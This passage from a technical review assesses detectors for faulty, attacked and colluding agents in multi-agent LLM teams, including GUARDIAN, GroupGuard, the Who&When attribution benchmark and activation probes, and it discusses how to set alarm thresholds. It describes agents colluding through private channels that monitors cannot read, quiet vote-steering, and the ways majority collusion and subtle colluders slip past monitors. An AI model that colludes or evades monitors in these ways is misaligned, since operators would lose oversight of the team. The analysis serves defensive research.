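Both groups also trained on simulated conversations that they knew to be clean. A company with months of real logs would first have to identify conversations without an attack, which is a kind of labeling.

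### How much the graph adds to the text

Comparing an agent with its team doesn't require a graph. The score in the first worked example uses every agent's message but none of the links, and so does BlindGuard's final score. BlindGuard uses the links only to compute the neighbour average.

Miao and colleagues tested a version that applied the same final score directly to the SentenceBERT embeddings, without the network g. The table shows AUROC on commonsense questions.

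| Topology | Prompt, text only | Prompt, BlindGuard | Memory, text only | Memory, BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Tree | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Star | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

BlindGuard beat a text-only version by as much as 20 points in star graphs, but did worse than that version against prompt injection in random graphs. On memory attacks it gained between one and five points. The text-only version also lacks BlindGuard's training, so even the larger gains may not come from the links between agents. In a separate test on PoisonRAG, Miao and colleagues kept the training but removed the neighbour average, the team average, or both. Performance fell when they removed either one, and fell sharply when they removed both.

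Pan and colleagues never tested XG-Guard without the links, but their other results suggest that the links have little effect in the sentence view. With the word view removed, AUROC was 0.907 on tool attacks and 0.876 on maths in all four topologies. On the other four tests, AUROC varied by less than half a point across topologies. If the pattern of links strongly affected the scores, changing a chain into a star should have changed the results.

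Research on other kinds of agent records also finds that detection often depends mostly on the text. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) compared models on records of agents' tool calls. A simple neural network with no graph nearly matched the best graph neural network. In the main test, ensembles of decision trees using the text embeddings beat every neural network.

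The graph seems to matter most when no single message reveals the attack. *GRAD* (2026), a defence that represents an agent's operations as a graph, tested its detector with text alone, with the graph alone and with both. When the attacker had split a harmful task across several operations, AUROC was 0.87 with text, 0.86 with the graph and 0.97 with both. For poisoned tool content, where the malicious instruction is in the text, AUROC was 0.80 with text, 0.67 with the graph and 0.78 with both.

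## Finding agents that are faulty but not attacked

In most tests so far, experimenters planted agents to mislead the team. An agent can do the same damage by accident. When agent 7 makes up a false claim about gold, a text filter has no injected instruction to find. Agent 7 also has no orders to defend the claim in every round, and its message may read just like a correct one.

*From Spark to Fire* distinguishes factuality errors from faithfulness errors. A factuality error is a false claim about the world, such as that gold conducts electricity poorly. A faithfulness error is a claim that contradicts or goes beyond the evidence given to the agent, such as one that cites the logs for something they do not contain. A monitor that records what each agent read can check for faithfulness errors without access to the right answer.

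An agent can also adopt a false claim without repeating it. If agent 5 recommends copper contacts because agent 7 called gold a poor conductor, a search for the false sentence will not find it in agent 5's message.

### How an honest error becomes the consensus

*From Spark to Fire* models the spread of one false claim. If s(j) is the chance that agent j currently holds the claim, the chance that an agent picks it up from the agents it reads is

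f = 1 − (1 − β × s(1)) × (1 − β × s(2)) × …

where β is the chance that one sender persuades one reader in one round. A second number, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim again. For a decentralised team, the best fit was a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. An agent that reads one believer then has a 37 per cent chance of adopting the claim, and one that reads three has a 75 per cent chance.

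The model predicts early growth when β × ρ exceeds δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix. In a complete graph of five agents, ρ is 4, so the claim should spread quickly. This test is unreliable for chains. A one-way chain has a ρ of 0 because no message returns to its sender, so the model predicts no early growth, but the claim reached 92 per cent of the agents in the chain experiment.

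If the fitted values come from the codeword experiments described earlier, they probably overstate how well an honest mistake spreads, because agents cannot check a random codeword and have little reason to drop it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) found the opposite trend in chains of three agents that refined one another's answers. The hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, although answer quality also fell slightly. Whether a team amplifies or corrects an error seems to depend on the task and on what the agents do with the messages they read.

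Correction is less likely after agents agree too early. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared how often an error occurred after an earlier error with how often it occurred at the same point in debates without the earlier one. After a premature consensus, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction. Premature consensus was also 1.4 times as likely after agents ignored a tool's result.

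Agents built on the same language model may also share a misconception from the first round, before they exchange any messages. In that case, the misconception does not spread along the graph's arrows, and a detector that looks for agents that differ from the rest is comparing them with a majority that is already wrong.

Some failures have no faulty agent. *Dittany* (2026) describes teams in which every agent completes its own work but the combined result leaves part of the user's request unanswered. *DIG to Heal* (2026) looks for breakdowns like this in the pattern of interactions, without reading what the agents wrote. It flags a team that submits its answer while work remains, a message that reaches nobody, and a task that agents keep passing on without doing. These checks would not flag an invented fact that agents pass along the normal route.

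### How GUARDIAN builds and scores its graph

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) presents a detector meant to catch both honest and injected errors in content. Its graph has one layer per round and one node per answer, so four agents that each answer three times produce 12 nodes. An arrow runs from agent 1's node in round 1 to agent 2's node in round 2 if agent 2 read that answer. BERT, an embedding model, turns each answer into a list of numbers for its node.

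GUARDIAN then tries to rebuild the latest layer, using the design of DOMINANT with a memory of earlier rounds. After a two-layer graph neural network has processed each round, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the rounds and gives each agent a short code. Two decoders rebuild the answers' embeddings and the links from these codes. Training minimises

rebuilding loss = α × answer error + (1 − α) × link error

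plus a penalty on how much information the codes keep about the input. The penalty comes from information bottleneck theory, which looks for the shortest description that still preserves what matters. A tight code has room for patterns that many agents share but not for the peculiarities of one, so an unusual answer comes back distorted. In the tests, an α between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best.

Suppose four agents' answers are embedded as the single numbers 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, and GUARDIAN reconstructs them as 0.15, 0.17, 0.15 and 0.45. The errors are 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.45, so agent 4 has by far the highest anomaly score.

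The score also includes the link error. But in a debate where every agent reads all the others, all agents have the same links, so the ranking should depend almost entirely on the text.

GUARDIAN trains during the conversation it is checking. After each round, it updates on the graph so far, leaving out agents it has already removed. It therefore needs neither labelled attacks nor the clean conversations that BlindGuard and XG-Guard require. However, any error it fails to remove becomes part of what it learns as normal.

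Between rounds, GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest score, along with its links. Zhou and colleagues define the task as removing every agent above a threshold, but their diagram and worked examples remove one agent per round. In one maths example, four agents disagreed, and GUARDIAN removed an attacker after the first round and an agent with an honest error after the second. The remaining two agreed on the correct answer, 8. If four sound agents happened to disagree, GUARDIAN would presumably remove two of them in the same way.

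### GUARDIAN's results on honest errors

The hallucination tests had no attacker, and the agents made their own mistakes. The main tests used four agents and 100 questions from each set, run three times. FEVER tests whether agents can judge if evidence supports a claim, and MATH contains competition problems. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct. DyLAN, a framework without an anomaly detector, selects the most useful agents and stops when they agree.

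| Model and questions | Plain debate | DyLAN | GUARDIAN, latest round only | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MATH | 34.6 | 40.8 | 49.3 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 52.3 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o, FEVER | 33.3 | 37.4 | 40.4 | 41.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MMLU | 77.3 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MATH | 57.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.2 |

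GUARDIAN beat plain debate in every comparison, but DyLAN achieved much of the same gain. On MMLU, MATH and FEVER, GUARDIAN's average lead over DyLAN was about three points with GPT-4o and Claude. With 100 questions per set, differences of that size could easily be chance. The 15-point lead on MATH with GPT-3.5 Turbo is too large to put down to chance, but it comes from the weakest of the three models.

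Some of GUARDIAN's advantage over plain debate must also come from stopping early. With GPT-4o on MMLU, it averaged 3.25 language model calls per question, while a full round among four agents takes four. Many runs must therefore have ended before every agent had answered, presumably because the first few agreed, and GUARDIAN cannot have removed any agents between rounds in those runs. Stopping at the first agreement is a poor safeguard against errors that the agents share.

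Zhou and colleagues report separately how often the agent GUARDIAN removed was at fault, giving more weight to early rounds. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 71 per cent on MMLU, 83 on MATH, 92 on FEVER and 67 on a set of biographies. The FEVER rate is probably high partly because agents were often wrong. Plain debate got only 31 per cent of those questions right, and if individual agents did about as well, removing one at random would have picked a faulty agent roughly 70 per cent of the time. The same rough calculation gives 45 per cent for MMLU, so GUARDIAN's margin over random removal is larger there. The measure also leaves out faulty agents that stayed in the team, and Zhou and colleagues give no false-positive rate.

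On MATH with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full version's accuracy fell from 56.2 per cent with four agents to 45.5 with seven, while that of the version that uses only the latest round rose from 49.3 to 53.2. Zhou and colleagues describe performance as consistent across team sizes, which is true of the other question sets but not of MATH.

### GUARDIAN's results on injected errors

For agent attacks, Zhou and colleagues chose one agent at random in the first round and prompted it to argue persuasively for a given answer. For message attacks, they altered every message one agent received between the first and second rounds. The comparison now includes Inspector, an extra agent that reads the messages and rewrites any it classifies as deliberately wrong. These are the GPT-4o results with four agents, again as the percentage of correct answers.

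| Attack and questions | Plain debate | DyLAN | Inspector | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, MMLU | 70.2 | 80.1 | 38.6 | 81.5 |
| Agent, MATH | 45.2 | 70.3 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| Agent, FEVER | 22.2 | 37.3 | 22.9 | 39.4 |
| Message, MMLU | 78.2 | 81.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| Message, MATH | 51.1 | 76.3 | 60.2 | 78.4 |
| Message, FEVER | 23.5 | 36.5 | 24.5 | 38.6 |

GUARDIAN lost three points on MMLU when an attacker joined the team, compared with ten for plain debate. It again led DyLAN by only one to three points. Inspector nearly halved the MMLU score under agent attack, so a monitor that rewrites messages can do more harm than the attacker.

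With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the agent GUARDIAN removed was at fault in 72 to 93 per cent of cases under agent attacks and 71 to 95 per cent under message attacks. The average over the four question sets was 84 per cent for agent attacks, 79 per cent for message attacks and 78 per cent for honest errors. GUARDIAN therefore seems to find honest errors only slightly less reliably than planted ones, although the comparison is rough because the share of faulty agents differs between the tests.

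### Finding the fault after a failed run

After a run fails, an investigator can read the whole log to find the cause. SentinelAgent does something similar when it traces an alarm back along a route, but its tests include no accuracy figures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, Who&When, to measure how well a language model can identify which agent caused a failure and when.

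It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from agent teams that a program assembled for individual questions and 58 from Magentic-One, the Microsoft agent team described earlier. Each run is labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves and marked the 15 to 30 per cent of labels they were unsure of. They discussed those until they agreed, then checked one another's work. Labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, which the experts had to judge from the log.

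A newer collection, Who&When Pro, reduces that uncertainty because its failures were created deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by injecting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping those that then failed. It has 12,326 runs, and the cause of each failure is known. However, the artificial errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested several ways of using GPT-4o to find the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of runs, averaged over tests that did and did not give it the correct final answer. Reading the log one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake was the best method for finding the step, and it found the right one in 14.2 per cent of runs.

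Neither method was good at finding both the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong. Without the correct answer to the task, reading the whole log at once found the step in 13.5 per cent of runs by the program-built teams, below the 19.1 per cent expected from guessing. Reading the log step by step found the agent in 26.0 per cent, also below chance.

### What a causal graph adds

Two graph-based methods from 2026 have published scores on the same benchmark. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, which divides the run into subtasks and links the steps that pass data to one another. A language model describes a correct result for each subtask. CHIEF then works backwards through the subtasks that did not meet these descriptions, separating the step that first corrupted the data from later steps that only used it. It ignores errors that the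 agents later corrected.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the nodes and links for each log, whereas CHIEF uses a fixed scheme for every run. A link records what a later step inherited from an earlier one and how that went wrong. A second model starts at a suspicious node and follows the links backwards, but it may blame an earlier step only if the error can be confirmed at that step in the original log.

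The table shows the percentage of correct labels when the method did not have access to the right final answer. It includes GraphTracer, a 2025 model trained on artificial failures with the help of dependency graphs.

| Method and model | Agent, program-built | Step, program-built | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
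| Step by step, GPT-4o | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Whole log, Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Step by step, Claude Opus 5 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 25.9 |
| GraphTracer | 67.4 | 44.4 | 69.7 | 28.0 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF, Claude Opus 5 | 64.3 | 45.2 | 51.7 | 19.0 |
| Adaptive graph, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.1 | 53.2 | 60.3 | 24.1 |
| Adaptive graph, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

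Better language models account for more of the progress than graphs do. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5 raised step accuracy on the whole log by 33 points for the program-built teams, and the adaptive graph added nine more. On the 58 Magentic-One runs, the adaptive graph found the right step in 17, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 5 reading step by step without a graph.

Much of the gain for weaker models came from a simpler change, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent. When Bakish and colleagues did this, Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the program-built teams rose from 21 to 48 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 20 to 45. Claude Opus 5 gained only two percentage points from the grouping and another three from a fixed set of influence links.

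CHIEF's scores also differ between research teams. Wang, Wu and colleagues obtained 72.4 per cent agent accuracy on Magentic-One with DeepSeek-V3.2, while Bakish and colleagues got 51.7 per cent from the released code with Claude Opus 5. The different model may explain part of that gap, since CHIEF's developers found its accuracy varied widely between models. Wang, Wu and colleagues also warn that the diagnosis can go wrong when the language model invents a link.

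### Why the agent is easier to name than the step

A method can identify the right agent even when it picks the wrong step, because one agent usually takes many steps. Magentic-One, for example, has five agents, but its logs run from 5 to 130 steps. When Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong step from raw logs, that step still belonged to the right agent 76 per cent of the time.

Some agents also fail more often than others. WebSurfer made more of the decisive errors in the Magentic-One logs than any other agent, so always blaming it would be more accurate than guessing at random. Knowing which agent fails most often is useful to a developer, and every method that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested correctly identified WebSurfer from the logs as a whole, even though each was often wrong about individual runs.

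Finding the faulty step requires separating the cause of a failure from its consequences, which often look worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues give an example in which the user wanted a place within a five-minute walk. The agents visibly broke that condition at step 19, but the original error could have been the Orchestrator's instruction at step 14 or WebSurfer's search at step 16.

Longer logs make the faulty step harder to find. In the original GPT-4o tests, the step accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero for runs of 93 steps or more. Accuracy improves if near misses count as correct, and the adaptive graph came within three steps of the labelled step in 84 per cent of the program-built runs. But those runs have at most ten steps, so a window of three steps either way can cover most of the log.

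### What a monitor can know during the task

A monitor that must act during the task faces a harder problem than any of these methods. Every run in Who&When failed, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a method would raise a false alarm on a successful one. An investigator also knows how the run ended, while a live monitor must predict whether a doubtful step will ruin the result or another agent will correct it.

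*ASCon* (2026) instructs a live detector not to report a failure solely because the run contains exploration, uncertainty or a later correction. This is sensible, but when an error occurs, the correction has not happened yet. Other agents may build on the mistake if the monitor waits for a correction, but reporting it immediately risks false alarms, which add up over a long run. A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per step would interrupt about 64 per cent of sound 50-step runs, assuming the alarms are independent.

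*Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) checks each agent's reasoning as soon as it finishes, by comparing it with stored examples of earlier failures. This is fast, but it works better for mistakes that resemble earlier ones than for new kinds of mistakes.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, instead trained a small model on both successful and failed runs to choose between "continue" and "alarm" after every step. Much of the training data is pairs of logs that are identical except that one ends with the decisive error, so the model has to learn what changed. Without training on these pairs, the model learned to call every step safe. They report an exact-detection score up to 19.9 per cent higher than that of the best commercial model they tested, and an average distance from the true step one third as large. These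 relative gains don't establish how often an operator could trust an alarm.

Predicting a failure before it happens seems harder still. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a language model did little better than chance at predicting premature consensus one round ahead. Simple rules caught most failures, but only because they flagged nearly every debate.

For now, a live monitor can more plausibly identify which agent to watch than which message to undo. Knowing the agent may justify a second check on WebSurfer's results, but a reliable repair requires knowing the message. For example, if the Orchestrator left out the five-minute limit at step 14 and the monitor flags step 16, restarting the team from step 15 would leave the faulty instruction in place.

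## Groups of agents that deviate together

Most of the detectors described so far look for one agent, or a few, that differ from the rest. That fails when most of the team deviates. Suppose an attacker controls three agents in a team of four, and their messages reduce to the numbers 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Only agent 4 is honest. A monitor that scores each agent by its distance from the mean of the other three gets this result:

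| Agent | Own number | Mean of the others | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (compromised) | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 4 (honest) | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The monitor flags agent 4, the only honest agent. If it then cuts agent 4 off, the other three agree perfectly and all score 0, so the team looks healthier than before. With two compromised agents and two honest ones, all four score 0.53, so the monitor cannot rank them.

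A group can cause the same error without being a majority. If two agents in a team of eight are compromised, an honest agent that reads only those two is the outlier among its neighbours, even though most of the team is honest. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, so the deviating agents were a majority. A monitor that compared all the agents on the board with one another might have rated the ones that stayed out as more unusual.

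### Attackers, colluders and teams that drift

In the simplest case, one attacker controls the whole group. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on agent teams, models this by adding text to several agents' system prompts telling them to cooperate towards the attacker's goal. A developer could catch some of these attacks by comparing the system prompt each agent is using with the approved version.

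Agents can also collude without being told to. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which players could accept a secret channel. Those that did used it to promise not to challenge each other, although no prompt asked for this. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) say that a group colludes if its members communicate and then all take a harmful action. The operator or another outside party decides what counts as harmful, so applying the definition doesn't require establishing what the agents want.

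A whole team may instead drift into unsafe behaviour without an attacker or any agreement among the agents. For example, each agent might stop running a safety check because it sees the others skip it. The monitor then needs a standard from outside the team, such as last month's logs or a rule that the check must run, because comparing the agents with one another cannot provide one. Monitors failed a direct test on teams that drift together, which is described later.

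### How GroupGuard looks for a group

Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, built a monitor for groups under one attacker. They model three attacks:

- **False consensus:** The attackers endorse one another, so that a wrong answer seems to have wide support, and question agents that disagree.
- **Targeted suppression:** The attackers keep questioning one honest agent until the others discount what it writes.
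- **Group exclusion:** The attackers support one another and reject whatever anyone else proposes.

An auditor, which is itself a language-model agent, labels each message as support, questioning or plain information. It adds the labels up over several rounds to make a graph in which the edges record how agents treat one another. GroupGuard then searches the support edges for tightly connected groups. It gives each group a false-consensus score:

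score = α × loyalty + (1 − α) × aggression

Loyalty is the average weight of the support edges between members. Aggression is the average weight of the questioning edges from members to outsiders. The group exclusion score has the same form but replaces aggression with dispersion, the share of outsiders that at least one member has questioned. Tao and colleagues weight the two parts equally.

Suppose two agents in a team of five support each other with weights of 0.9 and 0.7, which gives a loyalty of 0.8.

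| What the pair does to the three outsiders | Aggression | Dispersion | False-consensus score | Exclusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both question one outsider, with weight 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Both question all three, with weight 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The exclusion score separates these two patterns, but the false-consensus score does not. Tao and colleagues meant aggression to measure concentrated pressure on dissenters, but the formula averages over all outsiders, so heavy pressure on one outsider counts the same as light pressure on all of them.

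For targeted suppression, GroupGuard looks for a victim first. It requires three signs:

- The agent receives far more questioning than average, by at least two standard deviations.
- Its trust score, the share of incoming edge weight that is support, has dropped by more than 0.2.
- The questioning comes from few sources.

The first condition is odd in a team of five, the size used in the main tests, because an agent can never be more than two standard deviations above the team's average, even if it receives all the questioning. Yet Tao and colleagues report detection accuracies of 84.3 and 84.7 per cent with the threshold set at three and four. The working system must differ from the description somehow, perhaps by calculating the average over something other than the team. The third condition is also odd, because its measure of concentration is highest when a single agent does all the questioning,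 which describes a lone critic better than a coordinated group.

### How it confirms and isolates the group

When the graph scores make an agent a suspect, GroupGuard gives it a honeypot question, a multiple-choice question designed to expose an attacker, before cutting it off. In one, a colleague points out a bug in the agent's code. Thanking the colleague and fixing the bug scores 0.1, while rallying allies to defend the code scores 1.0. If the answers confirm the suspicion, GroupGuard permanently removes the agent's outgoing links.

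An optimiser searches for the questions with the largest gap between the average scores of attackers and honest agents. It measures the gap in a simulation where each agent is labelled as an attacker or honest. GroupGuard therefore relies on labelled attackers, although it doesn't train a graph neural network and Tao and colleagues call it "training-free".

The honeypot tests whether an agent is inclined to gang up on another agent, so it is suited to detecting agents that have been prompted to do that. A team that had gradually started skipping a safety check would probably pass the test.

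### GroupGuard's detection rates

The main tests used two attackers in a team of five, up to three rounds of discussion and 100 questions from each of five sets. Two attackers acting independently misled the teams into a wrong answer on an average of 27 to 47 per cent of questions, depending on the model and attack. Two coordinated attackers did so on 43 to 54 per cent. Coordination therefore seems to help attackers, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the appendix gives rates 7 to 14 percentage points higher than the main results for what appears to be the same test with DeepSeek-V3.1.

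The next table shows detection accuracy in per cent, averaged over three models. AutoDefense uses several language models to judge the text of a response, without a graph.

| Attack | AutoDefense | G-Safeguard | GroupGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus | 66.1 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| Targeted suppression | 64.0 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Group exclusion | 74.6 | 81.4 | 83.0 |

GroupGuard clearly beat the text-based method. It lost one of its nine comparisons with G-Safeguard, which was not designed for groups, and its lead was at most 2.4 points for any combination of model and attack, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

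GroupGuard's detection of false consensus also depended mostly on the honeypot. The graph alone reached 63.4 per cent accuracy, and adding the honeypot questions raised this to 83.2 per cent. If accuracy means the share of agents classified correctly, flagging no agents would have scored 60 per cent.

GroupGuard found between 75 and 98 per cent of attackers, and between 71 and 90 per cent of the agents it flagged were attackers. Two in five agents were attackers, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7 to 20 per cent of honest agents. Every team contained attackers, so the results do not measure how often GroupGuard would raise false alarms in ordinary work.

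Tao and colleagues also report that GroupGuard kept working in teams of 10 and 20 agents. But the three accuracies they give for 20 agents (83.2, 85.4 and 88.0) are identical to DeepSeek's detection accuracies with five agents. One set may have been copied by mistake, so the evidence on larger teams is weak.

### How much collusion shows in public messages

GroupGuard's attackers have to support and question others openly, but real colluders may do so less. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, ran simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, some members had a secret instruction to steer the vote towards an option that the evidence did not support. When two or more members had this instruction, they also had a private channel that the monitors could not read.

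In 57 per cent of those runs, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. Most of these quiet attempts failed, but an operator would still want to know about them.

Text monitors detected collusion much better when they could see the result of the vote. Two language models that judged the transcript had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote, but only 0.67 before it. A rule that checked only whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.99, but it cannot work before the vote. The next table therefore uses only the discussion, with each monitor set to raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of the 1,900 runs without collusion.

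| Monitor | Attempts caught (%) |
|---|---|
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 20 |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the task | 18 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 10 |
| Mistral Small as judge | 25 |
| Classifier given every agent's public position in every round | 5 |
| Best activation probe | 86 |

Mohsin and Rahman describe the classifier that follows public positions as an upper bound on what a monitor can detect by reading the record. Four text monitors beat it, so it can't be an upper bound for all of them, but no text monitor caught more than a quarter of the attempts.

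The activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of each agent's language model as it writes. It needs access to those activations, so it cannot be used on closed models reached over the internet. It also worked when most of the team deviated, catching between 82 and 95 per cent of attempts by groups of two to seven agents. In the earlier tests of an activation-based detector in *When Agents Go Rogue*, deviating agents made up at most 40 per cent of the team.

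A probe can handle a majority because training fixes which direction is bad. Mohsin and Rahman also tested a rule that searches for the most suspicious group by calculating

S = (mean of suspects − mean of the rest) / √(1/number of suspects + 1/number of the rest)

If the team's values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 instead measure how closely each agent resembles a colluder, the three compromised agents together get an S of 0.69, higher than any other group, and the honest agent alone gets −0.69. In the first example, the values described only what the agents wrote, so the monitor could not determine which side was wrong.

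### Teamwork that looks the same

The probe's 86 per cent needs a large qualification, because the probe mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude. Mohsin and Rahman included agents that received the same secret instruction and refused it. When they removed the instruction from the text the model processed, the best probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Detecting the instruction is useful if an attacker has inserted one that the operator cannot see, but it does not show that the agent obeyed.

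They also rebuilt the detector from *When Agents Go Rogue*, whose code is not public. It flagged 88 per cent of colluders, but also 85 per cent of refusers and 76 per cent of agents that used a private channel for honest coordination. It flagged 19 per cent of ordinary committee members. An operator who relied on it would often punish agents for planning their work together.

Another probe was trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen whether to join, and it came closer to detecting that decision. It caught 45 per cent of attempts at the same false-alarm rate, and honest coordinators were its worst source of false alarms.

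Honest agents can also produce the graph patterns used to detect groups that deviate together. If three honest agents agree on the right answer and question a fourth that has it wrong, they form the pattern that GroupGuard scores as false consensus. An agent may also challenge proposals because that is its assigned role, like the evaluator in GroupGuard's own tests. Two specialists may support each other in every round because they both know the subject.

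It can even be hard to tell whether agents colluded. Rose and colleagues tested pairs of agents that had to approve or reject each other's work. A software fault kept the agents from sharing enough information to check the work properly. At least one agent approved work it should not have in 229 of 480 rounds, but agents stated reasoning about colluding in only two of those rounds. In the others, they may have colluded without saying so or just judged badly. Three of five detectors trained on instructed collusion did no better than chance in this setting, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

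SentinelAgent's developers claim that it detects collusion too, but they have not measured how often.

### Signals that take several episodes

A run of favours may be much stronger evidence of collusion than a single favour. In the game with the secret channel, the colluders' challenge rate fell from 97.6 to 30.7 per cent, which would appear as missing edges in a graph of challenges. If each decision were independent, a player with the higher rate would pass up two challenges in a row about once in 1,700 times, and a player with the lower rate would do so about half the time. Few signals are this strong, and this one works only if the monitor knows how often honest players challenge.

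On kinds of task that were not in the training data, the best method in the tests by Rose and colleagues caught 38 per cent of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They propose combining evidence across episodes. The monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each episode by a number that averages at most 1 when nobody colludes:

new total = old total × evidence from this episode

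If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. If each episode doubles the total, the alarm sounds after seven episodes, since 2⁷ is 128. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this on agents.

Some signals appear only across many episodes. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) considers suppliers' agents that secretly agree who will win each auction. Each bid looks reasonable alone, but over many auctions a monitor can test whether the wording or timing of one agent's bids predicts who wins. It can then repeatedly shuffle the agents' names and redo the calculation to estimate what chance would produce. If one supplier's late bids coincide with a rival's wins 14 times, compared with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 after shuffling,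 the real pattern is three standard deviations above chance. Two honest suppliers that serve different regions could produce a similar pattern, so the monitor would have to compare suppliers in similar circumstances. Ghanem gives only placeholder results, so the detection rate is unknown.

An operator that can rerun agents can also replay logged messages to a fresh copy of the suspected partner and to an uninvolved agent in the same role, as *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes. If the exact wording affects the partner's actions more than the uninvolved agent's, the messages may carry a private meaning. This test cannot find collusion that needs no messages, like that of the pricing agents mentioned earlier. Even a record of their prices might not show whether they colluded, because prices also rise together when costs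 do.

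## Setting the alarm threshold

Most of the detectors described so far produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. For their committees, Mohsin and Rahman set each monitor to flag 1 per cent of the runs without collusion. Many other tests avoid this decision by reporting AUROC, which needs no threshold, or by flagging the same number of agents in every team.

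Suppose a detector has scored ten harmless runs and four attacked ones:

- **Harmless:** 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70
- **Attacked:** 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90

| Alarm at or above | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 10 |

All three rows come from the same detector, with an AUROC of 0.925. Developers of agent monitors have used four rules to choose among such thresholds:

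| Rule | What the developer needs | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of flags | Only the team's scores | How many agents to flag |
| Quantile of harmless scores | Clean runs | The share of harmless runs to flag |
| Best recall within a budget | Clean runs and labelled attacks | The highest acceptable false-positive rate |
| Median plus a margin | Clean runs | The width of the margin |

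### A fixed number of flags

Miao and colleagues flag the three highest-scoring agents in every team, as do Pan and colleagues. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same set-up as eight agents and three attacks, so the number of flags equals the number of attackers. Each missed attacker means one honest agent is flagged in its place.

The rule works much worse when the number of attackers is different. The next table assumes a perfect detector, which ranks every attacker above every honest agent.

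| Attackers in a team of eight | Attackers flagged | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to find | 3 of 8 |
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 |

Like SentinelNet's fixed blacklist, the rule flags agents even when the whole team is honest. Its false-positive rate in that case is 37.5 per cent. A better detector would not lower this rate, because the rule uses only the order of the scores, not their size.

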